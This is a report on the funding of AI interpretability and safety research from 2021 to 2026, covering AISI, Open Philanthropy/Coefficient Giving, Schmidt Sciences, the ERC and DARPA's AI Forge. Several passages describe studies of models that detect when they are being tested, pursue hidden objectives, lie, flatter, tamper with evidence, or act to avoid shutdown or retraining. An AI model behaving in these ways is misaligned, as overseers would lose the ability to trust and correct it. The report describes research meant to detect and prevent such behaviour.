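The award most clearly for interpretability went to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. According to the institute, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, who also lead research groups at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, won funding for five full-time researchers over two years. They are studying test awareness, a model's ability to tell when someone is evaluating it, and have promised to release probing methods and steering code.

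In this kind of work, researchers collect prompts from tests and from real use, and train a probe on the model's activations to tell the two apart. They then weaken the direction the probe finds and see whether the model behaves worse. If it normally refuses 95% of harmful requests but only 70% after the change, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising that it was being tested. Researchers would also need to weaken random directions by the same amount, to check whether the change damaged the model's ability to refuse anything.

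In this case, the funder and academics also influenced each other. AISI's agenda repeatedly cites a 2025 paper on test awareness by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Abdelnabi had therefore helped put the problem on AISI's agenda before the team won a grant to work on it.

AISI picked out three projects to illustrate its range, none of which examines the internals of a trained network. In one, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Their optimiser should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, whereas the solution an ordinary optimiser will reach is hard to predict. This might let developers steer training towards safer solutions. Ganguli had already received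 interpretability funding through Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, but this safety funding is for learning theory.

### Did "Security" change the calls?

The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The following month, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* linked the new fund to the institute's "renewed security focus" and to national security, public confidence and economic growth. The announcement did not mention disinformation or worker training, which the Systemic Safety Grants had covered.

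If anything, interpretability research fared better after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, despite what the new name suggests. The institute's only call under the old name was about society, while under the new name it funded research on models that lie, with a much larger budget. The Challenge Fund announcement still quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, describing alignment and human oversight as key open questions in "technical AI safety". The wording did change, however. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks how to stop AI systems from taking or attempting actions that threaten "our collective security", which is roughly Open Philanthropy's 2021 concern restated in terms of security.

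The new name may not have caused any of this, since AISI had settled the systemic scheme's scope in 2024 and may always have intended to fund technical work next. By 2026 its own researchers were making the technical case for such work. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after something goes wrong.

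### Canada's share

Canada also has a national safety institute, which funds academic research through CIFAR. The institute and CIFAR both joined the Alignment Project at its launch, so some Canadian support for alignment goes through a competition run from London. AISI disclosed the size of OpenAI's contribution when it announced the awards, but not Canada's.

Scientist AI has the strongest Canadian connection of the projects AISI described. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and is interpretability only in the broad sense. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. The designers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. But the sentences the two networks exchange may not reflect the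 computation behind them, so researchers may still have to examine the networks' internals.

Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its direction. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so his seat does not mean the advisory board chose LawZero. But it shows how few senior people in this field can advise a funder without also leading work it might fund.

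### European grants without a safety case

The European Research Council (ERC) funds projects that researchers propose themselves, and it does not publish a list of safety problems. Its Starting Grants support early-career scientists, including those in Israel. In 2024 it planned to award 494 of these grants, worth €780 million in total, with a success rate of 11%, according to Technion (2024). The Alignment Project's entire budget would have paid for about 20 grants of average size.

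One grant went to Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, already an Open Philanthropy grantee, for Control-LM, a project on the internal mechanisms of language models. The summary in CORDIS's *Interpreting and controlling large language models* lists bias, invented facts, flawed reasoning and outdated information as the faults to correct. These are everyday problems for chatbot users, and the summary does not mention deception or loss of control. Belinkov promised "safer" control of models, so a researcher may offer a safety benefit even when the funder does not require one.

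In September 2026 Michael Hahn of Saarland University (2026) won €1.5 million over five years from the ERC to develop a theory that predicts when language models will make mistakes. The subject is closer to learning theory than to reverse-engineering, but the length of the grant would suit either, since five years is long enough for a student to complete a doctorate, whereas the ELLIS team has two years.

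European grants are rarely a paper's only funding. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), on AI agents that investigate other models, acknowledges funding from Control-LM, the Israel Science Foundation, Coefficient Giving, an American army laboratory, a DARPA programme, an MIT-IBM laboratory and the carmaker Hyundai. AISI is not among the paper's funders, though its 2025 list of research problems included whether such agents could diagnose a model's faults as well as find them.

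## Philanthropic calls that demand practical results, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences still offered money for interpretability research, but they began asking for evidence that looking inside a model helps people do something they could not do with simpler methods. The European Research Council, by contrast, judges projects on scientific quality alone.

Much of the doubt was about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By early 2025 they were the most widely studied way of finding features, and researchers had begun to check whether the features were useful.

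### Testing sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Suppose an auditor wants to flag requests for help with fraud and has only twenty labelled examples. An ordinary probe must learn from them which combination of several thousand activations signals fraud, and it may learn a different pattern instead. If an SAE has already isolated a "fraud" feature, the auditor only has to find that feature and read its activation. SAEs should therefore help most when the data are scarce or bad.

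In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. They made the task hard in four ways: few examples, a lopsided mix of yes and no, some wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. For the SAE probes, they picked the features whose activation differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on only those features. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers that worked directly on the activations.

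Counting wins would have been misleading, because across 113 datasets even a poor method comes first on some by luck. The group instead imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on each dataset, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then applies it to fresh data. The value of SAEs is whatever they add to that practitioner's toolkit:

gain = score(ordinary methods + SAE probes) − score(ordinary methods)

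Combining SAE probes with ordinary ones would have produced a gain if the SAE probes had captured something the ordinary ones missed, but the group could not find a combination that did so consistently. SAEs also looked promising at first for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but the researchers then got similar results without them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached much the same view in March 2025. It found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even requests of unfamiliar kinds, on which SAE probes did clearly worse. The team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. The two results are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda led the DeepMind team and co-wrote the earlier paper.

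Later work narrowed the implications of these failures. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues pointed out that the failures came from tasks that start with a known concept. A researcher who has labels for fraud can train a probe on them directly, without a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder may still find a concept that nobody thought to label, which is what Olah had wanted from interpretability in 2021.

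An experiment at Anthropic gave some support to this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the goal, using SAEs and other tools. The fourth could use only the model's outputs and failed. But the successful teams could also search the model's training data, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of access beyond a model's outputs than for the value of SAEs.

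### Open Philanthropy's seven kinds of transparency

Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about interpretability before most of these results came out. In early February 2025, a few weeks before Kantamneni and colleagues published, it launched a new call for technical safety research and told applicants that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited and that few interpretability methods had beaten black-box ones. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough (*Request for Proposals*, 2025).

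The 2021 call had four research directions, and this one had 21 areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it most wanted to fund and put a dagger on three for which it would set a high bar. It acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew. A professor with a good idea in an area no evaluator followed could still apply, but would start at a disadvantage.

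Most of the interpretability work came under "model transparency", which had seven areas.

| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Interpretability that helps with realistic tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave |
| Activation monitoring | None | Tests of how well probes catch subtly harmful actions |
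| Finding feature representations | None | New ways to find features, especially ones other than SAEs |
| Toy models | None | Small models that reproduce some difficulty in understanding large ones |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Small models that can do little in one step but a lot when they reason at length in words |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Standard tasks on which researchers can compare methods |
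| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New kinds of language model that are easier to interpret |

Open Philanthropy gave its only star to the area where a method has to be useful in practice. It advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally pick one with a star, so a group that could describe its work as either feature-finding or an application had a strong reason to call it an application. SAE research remained eligible. Open Philanthropy said only that it wanted to diversify beyond the most popular method, which is sensible for a funder even if that method works.

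In 2021 Olah asked for methods that could uncover algorithms nobody expected. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was open to "everything from useful kludges to new ideas for making models more transparent". A probe that detects a harmful action without explaining it is such a kludge, and would have been a poor fit for Olah's call.

It is a little puzzling that Open Philanthropy discouraged applications to build networks designed to be interpretable. Olah had welcomed such networks if they performed as well as ordinary ones. In 2025 Open Philanthropy dropped that condition and asked only for a model at least as good as Pythia, an older family of research models. One likely reason for the discouragement is that even a modest language model costs a lot to train, and companies would have little reason to adopt a weaker design. But the applicants it most wanted in this area were people who would make models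 reason in natural language, and that work largely overlapped with "externalizing reasoning", which had no dagger.

Another starred area used model internals but sat in a neighbouring group. It concerned misbehaviour that is too rare for testers to see. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one prompt in a million. A tester who tries n random prompts sees at least one failure with probability

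1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

which reaches 95% only when n is about three million. If the model then answers 100 million prompts a day, it will fail about a hundred times daily. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use the structure of a model's activations to estimate such probabilities without waiting for a failure. They might, for example, work out which activations would produce the disastrous output and estimate how often ordinary prompts come close to them.

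### The price of admission

Open Philanthropy explained the call with two scenarios. In the first, AI systems become able to do most office work within a few years and accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Open Philanthropy cited cases in which models had acted strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. In the second, AI systems become far more capable than people, and safety methods that depend on people not being outwitted stop working. Open Philanthropy told applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations".

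The requirement was firmer in 2021, when every proposal had to explain how its result would reduce the risk. Still, the later warning matters to an academic who thinks the scenarios far-fetched. Someone building toy models to study how networks store features can easily connect this work to the risk, because if people cannot find features in a small model, they have little hope of finding a dangerous goal in a large one. But Open Philanthropy had no way of checking whether applicants believed this argument.

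Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest, whereas NSF's 2023 safety programme asked for up to 15 pages. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and the upper figure was five times the normal limit in 2021. Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money for new university laboratories, which affects who becomes a professor as well as what professors study. It invited people on the academic job market to apply even if they might go into industry instead.

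The call was also open to existing nonprofits and to people who wanted to found new ones. Open Philanthropy described it as partly an experiment to gauge demand. The $40 million was a forecast, and it is unclear how much Open Philanthropy eventually spent or what share reached universities. The largest publicly announced grants of the following year went to nonprofits. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from a nonprofit safety laboratory, lists Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, among the main backers. Some of that money may have come through the call.

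### $160 million for one nonprofit

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had existed for about a month. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call and nearly ten times the total awarded under the 2021 call.

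Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. An applicant to the 2025 call who wanted a few hundred thousand dollars could have waited longer. The Resolution founders' long records, which Coefficient Giving could judge, help explain the difference.

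Resolution's founders came from organizations that give grants in this field and from organizations that receive them. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and others came from its alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, had given up a tenured post to join Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The departures from the institute may partly explain why it told academics in August 2026 not to expect another round like the Alignment Project that year.

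Resolution said it needed to be so large in order to move quickly. It argued that universities and small nonprofits were already doing good theory and careful experiments, but at "academic speed", while companies built more capable systems with tighter feedback and more resources. It wanted a concentrated team, pay well above academic norms, GPUs for small and medium experiments, and a large budget for AI models to help prove theorems. A university could supply some of this but would struggle to match the pay.

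The grant is mainly for alignment theory and experiments, and interpretability is only one of several related fields, so the $160 million should not be counted as money withdrawn from interpretability groups. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Coefficient Giving cut university grants to pay for it. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers, some of whom may be academics. But if the same funder thinks universities are too slow for its most urgent research, professors have reason to wonder how long their own grants will last. Bau's 2024 grant, for instance, was for two years.

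### Eric Schmidt's route into safety funding

Schmidt Sciences came to the subject through a partnership between OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In December 2023, OpenAI announced that the partnership would provide $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, with interpretability among the named topics. University laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the programme in May 2024, after its two leaders left.

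Schmidt Sciences also supported a second fund that included company money, the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropies in late 2023, and it held more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The institute that managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Academics who depended on either fund faced the risk that a company programme could quickly change hands or lose its sponsor.

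Schmidt Sciences then started its own programme. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists 27 projects, with an average of about $370,000 each. Grantees included Yoshua Bengio in Quebec, Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon (who sits on OpenAI's board) and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) names two more at the University of Illinois. The money was for better ways to test language models. Schmidt Sciences argued that existing safety tests were limited and that university researchers lacked the resources to improve them, so it also provided computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

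Only one of the 27 project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* contains the word "interpretability". That project uses mechanistic interpretability to detect test-set contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during training. A contaminated model may score 95% on an exam because it remembers the answers. If researchers could see whether it was recalling an answer or working one out, they would know how far to trust the score. The project uses interpretability to make a test more reliable, and it would have suited the starred area in Open Philanthropy's call.

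The second round, also in 2025, was about models that spend extra computing on long reasoning before they answer. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 per project for 12 to 18 months. Applicants had 500 words to name what they considered the most critical safety challenge or opportunity created by these models, explain why it was critical and propose a way to address it. Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects, which would receive up to $10 million in total. Only one recipient has announced an individual sum. Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

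None of the 20 titles mentions interpretability, though several concern the closely related question of whether the steps a reasoning model writes out really produced its answer. Some of these teams may examine activations to find out, which a count of titles would miss, as it did with NSF's awards. But only one of the 47 projects was explicitly about interpretability, so it is fairly clear that Schmidt Sciences had not yet made the subject a priority.

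### What the 2026 interpretability call asked for

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened a call for interpretability alone, with a deadline of 26 May. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years, and applicants could request the full $1 million for a one-year project. Schmidt Sciences called the programme a pilot and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

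The call concerned deception by language models, defined broadly to cover statements the model knows to be false, false confidence, flattery that overrides the truth, tampering with evidence, misleading claims about the model's own abilities, and leaving out information the model knows the user needs. If a travel assistant recommends a hotel without mentioning the building work next door, a detector would have to establish that the model represents the building work and represents it as something this traveller would want to know about.

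Schmidt Sciences wanted researchers to detect deceptive behaviour in models and then correct it through steering. A successful steering method would change only that behaviour, work in realistic settings and outperform both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Prompting can be as simple as telling the model to be honest, and a steering method that does worse than that has no practical use, even if it makes the model more truthful. Fine-tuning trains the model on examples of honest answers.

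The call also invited applications of these methods, such as building a display that shows users how truthful a model appears to be or measuring whether a new training technique makes models more deceptive.

Schmidt Sciences said it was interested in negative results showing where black-box fine-tuning consistently outperforms every steering method based on interpretability. A professor could therefore propose to demonstrate such a result, and doing so carefully would count as a success. Few funders promise this, and it makes the demand for baselines much fairer, because a team whose method performed worse would otherwise be tempted to choose a weaker baseline.

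The exclusions took up almost as much thought as the invitations. Schmidt Sciences ruled out studies of persuasion that do not analyse the model's reasoning, and SAE research that does not measure an effect on monitoring or steering. It then named other interpretability problems that would be out of scope unless the team also measured their effect on deceptive behaviour:

- predicting how a model will generalise
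- making a model's reasoning more accurate
- extracting knowledge from models, and using AI for science
- improving human-AI collaboration through transparent reasoning
- general-purpose auditing
- resistance to adversarial attack, and drawing out hidden capabilities

DARPA's entire explainable-AI programme was about human-AI collaboration through transparent reasoning, and Olah's hope of reading a network to find problems nobody had thought of is general-purpose auditing. These had been two of funders' main reasons for supporting interpretability since 2016, but they were no longer enough to qualify a project for the largest interpretability call from a private funder that year.

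### A contest to measure what access is worth

Schmidt Sciences was meanwhile funding a direct test of its main assumption. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, a blinded contest would require teams to show that interpretability tools can reveal deceptive behaviour that the teams do not know about in advance. Cadenza Labs, a lie-detection research group, ran the contest in July 2026 with NDIF, the NSF-funded platform at Northeastern. In *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs asks how much access to a model's weights and activations adds to black-box tools.

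The organisers needed lies that no detector had seen, so they paid independent teams to produce them. Each team could receive $10,000 on acceptance, up to $2,000 in computing and another $15,000 on delivery. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) reports that nine such teams made datasets, so the stipends could reach $225,000, more than four times the $50,000 in prizes for the detectors. That seems the right priority, because it is easy to overrate a lie detector when its builders also choose the lies used to test it.

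The organisers also had to define a lie. They asked a model about a topic several times without any pressure to lie, and if its answers agreed, they treated those answers as its belief. They counted a later statement that contradicted this belief as a lie, as well as a report that code ran when the model had seen it fail the tests.

Entrants competed on two tracks. On the black-box track, they could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model. On the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's internals. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that led both tracks for most of the month, gives a detailed account in its *Aletheia Retrospective* (2026). The final week's ranking used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector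 scores 1.

| Method | Access | Easier dataset | Harder dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' small trusted judge | Black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe | White-box | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI's entry | Black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's entry | White-box | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

The organisers' own probes did worse than a small language model that judged honesty by reading the conversation. EleutherAI improved this judge a great deal, mostly by giving it better instructions. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the reply it was judging. It then reduced that reply to a list of factual claims before deciding whether the reply was honest. It made this decision twice, with the two options in opposite order, because language models can favour whichever option comes first.

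EleutherAI's white-box entry scored 0.945 and its black-box entry 0.926, a gain of 0.019 and the same kind of gain that Kantamneni and colleagues had measured for SAEs. In every thousand pairs of a lie and an honest statement, the black-box entry put 74 in the wrong order and the white-box entry 55, about a quarter fewer. SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the last day, scoring roughly 0.97 with white-box access and 0.95 without, again a gap of about 0.02. These scores were on validation data, which entrants had a month to tune against, while the final placings depended on a hidden test set.

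The gain was real but small, and it is weak evidence for the value of interpretability in the usual sense. EleutherAI's main white-box addition showed the suspect model its own conversation, asked whether the final reply had been honest, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no. The team also trained a simple probe, but used it only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. Neither step required understanding how the model lies. All five linear probes that the team tested rated honest statements as more suspicious than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

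The contest may still overstate how well black-box methods work. A judge that knew a few facts could check most of the lies, and some were absurd, such as a claim that Somalia is a kind of pasta. EleutherAI expects checking to get harder as models become more capable, because a weak judge cannot check a claim it does not understand, and a long report can mislead without a false sentence. If so, a difference of 0.02 today is weak evidence of how much activations will matter in a few years.

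*Did You Lie?* gives a reason to expect less of lie detectors. It describes tests of four, two of which were probes. Across 31 models that researchers had told to lie, the detectors did better on the more capable models. On 13 models that researchers had trained to lie, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities performed much worse. A model that had picked up deception during its own training, which is what the funders fear, would presumably be more like the second group.

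### The awards due in summer

Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on its interpretability proposals in summer 2026. Its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, has news up to 28 October and lists 28 new AI2050 fellows, $10 million for AI and the humanities and $26 million for climate research, but no interpretability awards. Universities often announce such grants before the funder does, but those announced in 2026 seem to belong to the previous year's round. For example, UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a grant to Atlas Wang, for removing sensitive knowledge from a model's reasoning, that closely matches one of the 20 projects of 2025.

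The delay may only reflect slow contracting, but it means that for now the effect of the narrow terms has to be judged from the terms themselves.

### Should a funder be this narrow?

The best argument for these terms is that interpretability had long lacked a common test. DARPA planned one but dropped it, so after four years it could not say which of its eleven teams had the best method. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grantees showed that they could edit facts and extract task vectors, but nobody had asked them to outperform a method without access to the model's weights. Researchers who never compare their tool with a simple alternative can spend years refining it when the alternative was better from the start, and SAEs came close to being an example.

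Deception is also a reasonable area in which to require a comparison between white-box and black-box methods. An expert can check a model's answer to a chemistry question, but if a model misreports its own intentions, its words are poor evidence of them. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's Deception Team, argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits here, and that without reliable detection of deception nobody can trust the other tests of a model's character. If white-box methods can't outperform black-box methods at detecting deception, they may struggle to do so on other tasks.

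However, these terms do shut out some basic research. Neither the modular-addition result nor the early work on how GPT-2 stores the location of the Space Needle would have qualified. The terms also favor some eligible methods over others. Researchers have one to three years and must beat a baseline, so the safe proposal is a better probe, which starts from a known concept and produces a score within weeks. Reverse-engineering a circuit takes longer and may not yield a detector. The SAE tests had the same bias, because they rewarded methods for acting on known concepts and did little to measure whether they could find new ones.

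The field's history strengthens this objection. In 2018, Bau and his colleagues removed objects from generated pictures by switching off units. They had NSF funding for computer vision and were not thinking about deceptive chatbots. Schmidt Sciences now asks researchers to develop steering for a practical purpose. Bau's work would probably not have qualified under a similar call in 2015, based on the practical purposes of that time.

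Schmidt Sciences opened two calls. One, on the science of trustworthy AI, closed nine days before the other and offered up to $1 million in a lower tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in an upper one. It included fundamental questions about what happens inside models, such as when a model has anything like internal beliefs or goals and how training produces them. Applicants could also study how a model comes to replace an intended aim with a stand-in, such as winning the user's approval instead of being helpful, and whether researchers can see the stand-in inside the network. Another question was when changing a model's features or circuits works better than training its behaviour.

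A basic project on representations was eligible, so the complaint that Schmidt Sciences abandoned basic research is too strong. But it had to compete with proposals on evaluation, oversight and groups of interacting AI agents. Schmidt Sciences preferred collaborations between several laboratories and was most interested in the upper tier. Its list of common reasons for rejection included vague methods of the "we will explore" kind and a failure to say what anyone would learn if the project did not work. These standards are fair, and they suit a researcher who already knows roughly what the experiment will be.

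The payment terms also favor practical results. Schmidt Sciences makes funding for later years depend on progress towards the goals in the proposal, both in *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) and in its joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation. This is hard on a professor who finds in the first year that the original goal was wrong, which can be the most useful finding in exploratory work. In 2021, Christiano advised spending as long as it took to understand one small piece of a network completely. A proposal to do that would have been unrelated to deception, and its first annual report might have covered only one neuron.

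## National security becomes the American rationale, 2025–2026

As private funders narrowed their interest in interpretability to deception, the US government took up the subject for military reasons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed DARPA to lead a technology programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA's partners would be NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the government's standards agency. The instruction, a single sentence on page 9, sets no budget and does not mention universities.

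That sentence became a footnote in DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that defines the programme of the same name. DARPA and NSF announced the programme on 1 June 2026. The programme made interpretability one of three named priorities, whereas NSF's 2023 safety call had given it one sentence among many requirements. In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues had asked the White House for sustained federal funding for interpretability and a shared platform, but the government chose a series of one-year projects.

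### Who chose the problems

DARPA settled most of the agenda at a workshop in January 2026. Participants included eight AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA does not name the companies, and its account of the workshop mentions no universities. DARPA also talked to the people who wrote the Action Plan. In June, it gave professors the finished list and invited them to solve the problems on it.

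Olah, a researcher, wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, whereas the future customers and suppliers of military AI wrote the questions at AI Forge. This makes sense because an intelligence agency knows better than a professor which failures would hurt it. But the agencies want to use these systems and the companies want to sell them, so neither had much reason to ask whether some uses should wait until researchers understand the systems better.

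After the workshop, the companies form a scientific advisory board, and a second board represents national security users. Above both, a Governing Council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead, provides the base funding and approves projects. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, described this structure in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), a talk to dialogue researchers that August. His diagram lists model credits and computing among members' contributions, and intellectual property, early software and a pool of talent among the outputs. DARPA also told companies that joining would expand their "national security credibility".

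### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA's report contains fifteen challenges, five for each of its three priorities: interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness. For interpretability, DARPA wants to move beyond explaining models in routine settings to what it calls operational interpretability, meaning methods that work on large systems, that other people can verify, and that suit the job of the person reading the explanation. Researchers would have to measure their success on tests that resemble real missions.

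| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Access to model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling causal interpretability | Predictions and audits based on the mechanisms that cause a decision | Needed |
| Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures | The root cause of a failure that follows a long series of steps | Ruled out |
| Automated interpretability at scale | Explanations that software writes and checks for different users | Left open |
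| Agentic AI interpretability | A trace of an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory | Needed for some of it |
| Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Ways to judge results that experts can't easily check | Not needed |

The causal challenge is closest to mechanistic interpretability. DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and it wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. Suppose a model ranks aircraft maintenance reports by urgency. A researcher finds a feature that is active whenever a report mentions vibration, and notices that these reports rank high. This is only a correlation, but if switching the feature off lowers their ranking, the researcher has evidence of a cause, which is roughly as far as Meng and Bau's causal tracing went. DARPA also wants the researcher to correctly predict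 that the ranking will go wrong at a desert base, where sand makes every engine vibrate.

DARPA also mentions using the same tools to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data. Schmidt Sciences excluded that topic from its 2026 call unless the project also measured an effect on deception. DARPA could therefore fund some basic research that no longer suited Schmidt Sciences, if the applicant could also describe a benefit to someone operating a military system.

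The long-horizon challenge concerns AI agents that take hundreds of steps and fail only at the end. Researchers have to find the cause without access to the model's internals. DARPA doesn't prescribe a method, but one simple approach is to restart the run from different points. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts takes 200 steps and then orders the wrong ones. Let f(t) be the share of reruns that fail when the investigator keeps everything up to step t and lets the agent redo the rest. The contribution of step t is

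effect(t) = f(t) − f(t − 1)

If 5% of reruns started after step 11 fail and 85% of those started after step 12 fail, then step 12, where the agent perhaps misread a unit of measurement, raised the failure rate by 80 percentage points. Testing all 200 steps with 20 reruns each would take 4,000 reruns. If there is only one such jump, an investigator can find it by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about eight rounds and 160 reruns. This method fails when the agent drifts off course gradually, which is one of the cases DARPA wants solved. Replaying is also impossible when the agent has acted on the outside world, for example by emailing a supplier, because the action can't be undone.

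This is interpretability only in the broad sense, but it suits a university group with model credits and no GPUs.

In the automation challenge, DARPA asks for software that turns a model's raw behaviour into explanations for different kinds of user, across text, images, audio and other sensor data. Experts analysing one model at a time cannot keep up with the number of models in use. But DARPA warns that automation may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. This is a change from its 2016 explainable-AI call, which accepted explanations that merely rationalised a system's answer.

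DARPA therefore wants continuous checking. One way to check an automatic explanation is to see whether a person or a second program can use it to predict what the model will do, without seeing the model. If the software describes a feature as "references to rivers", the checker should be able to predict from that description alone which of a hundred new passages will activate the feature. The description would fail if the feature also responded to high-street banks. The same test works on a black box, with the model's answers in place of a feature's activations, so the challenge is open to both black-box methods and methods that look inside the model.

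The agent challenge concerns why a system took a particular series of actions, rather than why a model produced a particular word. Anyone who runs an agent can log the tools it uses and what it writes to its memory, which explains part of its behaviour, but its plans may exist only in its activations. DARPA wants methods that reconstruct an agent's internal state and show how far ahead it is planning. It also suggests "fingerprints" that would trace odd behaviour to a particular component or training process. For example, if one agent deleted a folder because of a bad note in its memory and another did so because training had rewarded tidying up, deleting the note would fix only the first.

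The science challenge concerns how people can evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than human experts. A computer can check a formal proof, but a proposed explanation of a disease may take years to confirm, and specialists may disagree about the evidence in the meantime. DARPA wants better ways to combine expert opinion with automated judges, and ways to test those judges. This work has little to do with interpretability, because a team could do it without asking why the model produced its hypothesis.

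Deception is the whole subject of the Schmidt Sciences call, but it comes up in these five challenges only as a danger of automated explanations. The programme is mainly about systems that fail by accident and people who need to find out why.

### From abstract to subcontract

DARPA began by asking universities what they could do. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), came out on the same day as the report and gave universities three weeks to answer. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by its provost or vice president for research, and DARPA refused to read responses from individual professors. DARPA also asked whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office collected material from people across the campus, according to CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA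 Request for Information*.

The route to money after that has several stages, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. GovSignals is the company that runs the programme's website.

1. A university joins the AI Forge Forum. It does not need an existing federal contract, as GovSignals' *AI Forge* explains.
2. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, posts a call for proposals. The university sends one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement.
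3. The Governing Council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where the lead investigator or a co-lead presents the project.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team works for twelve months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

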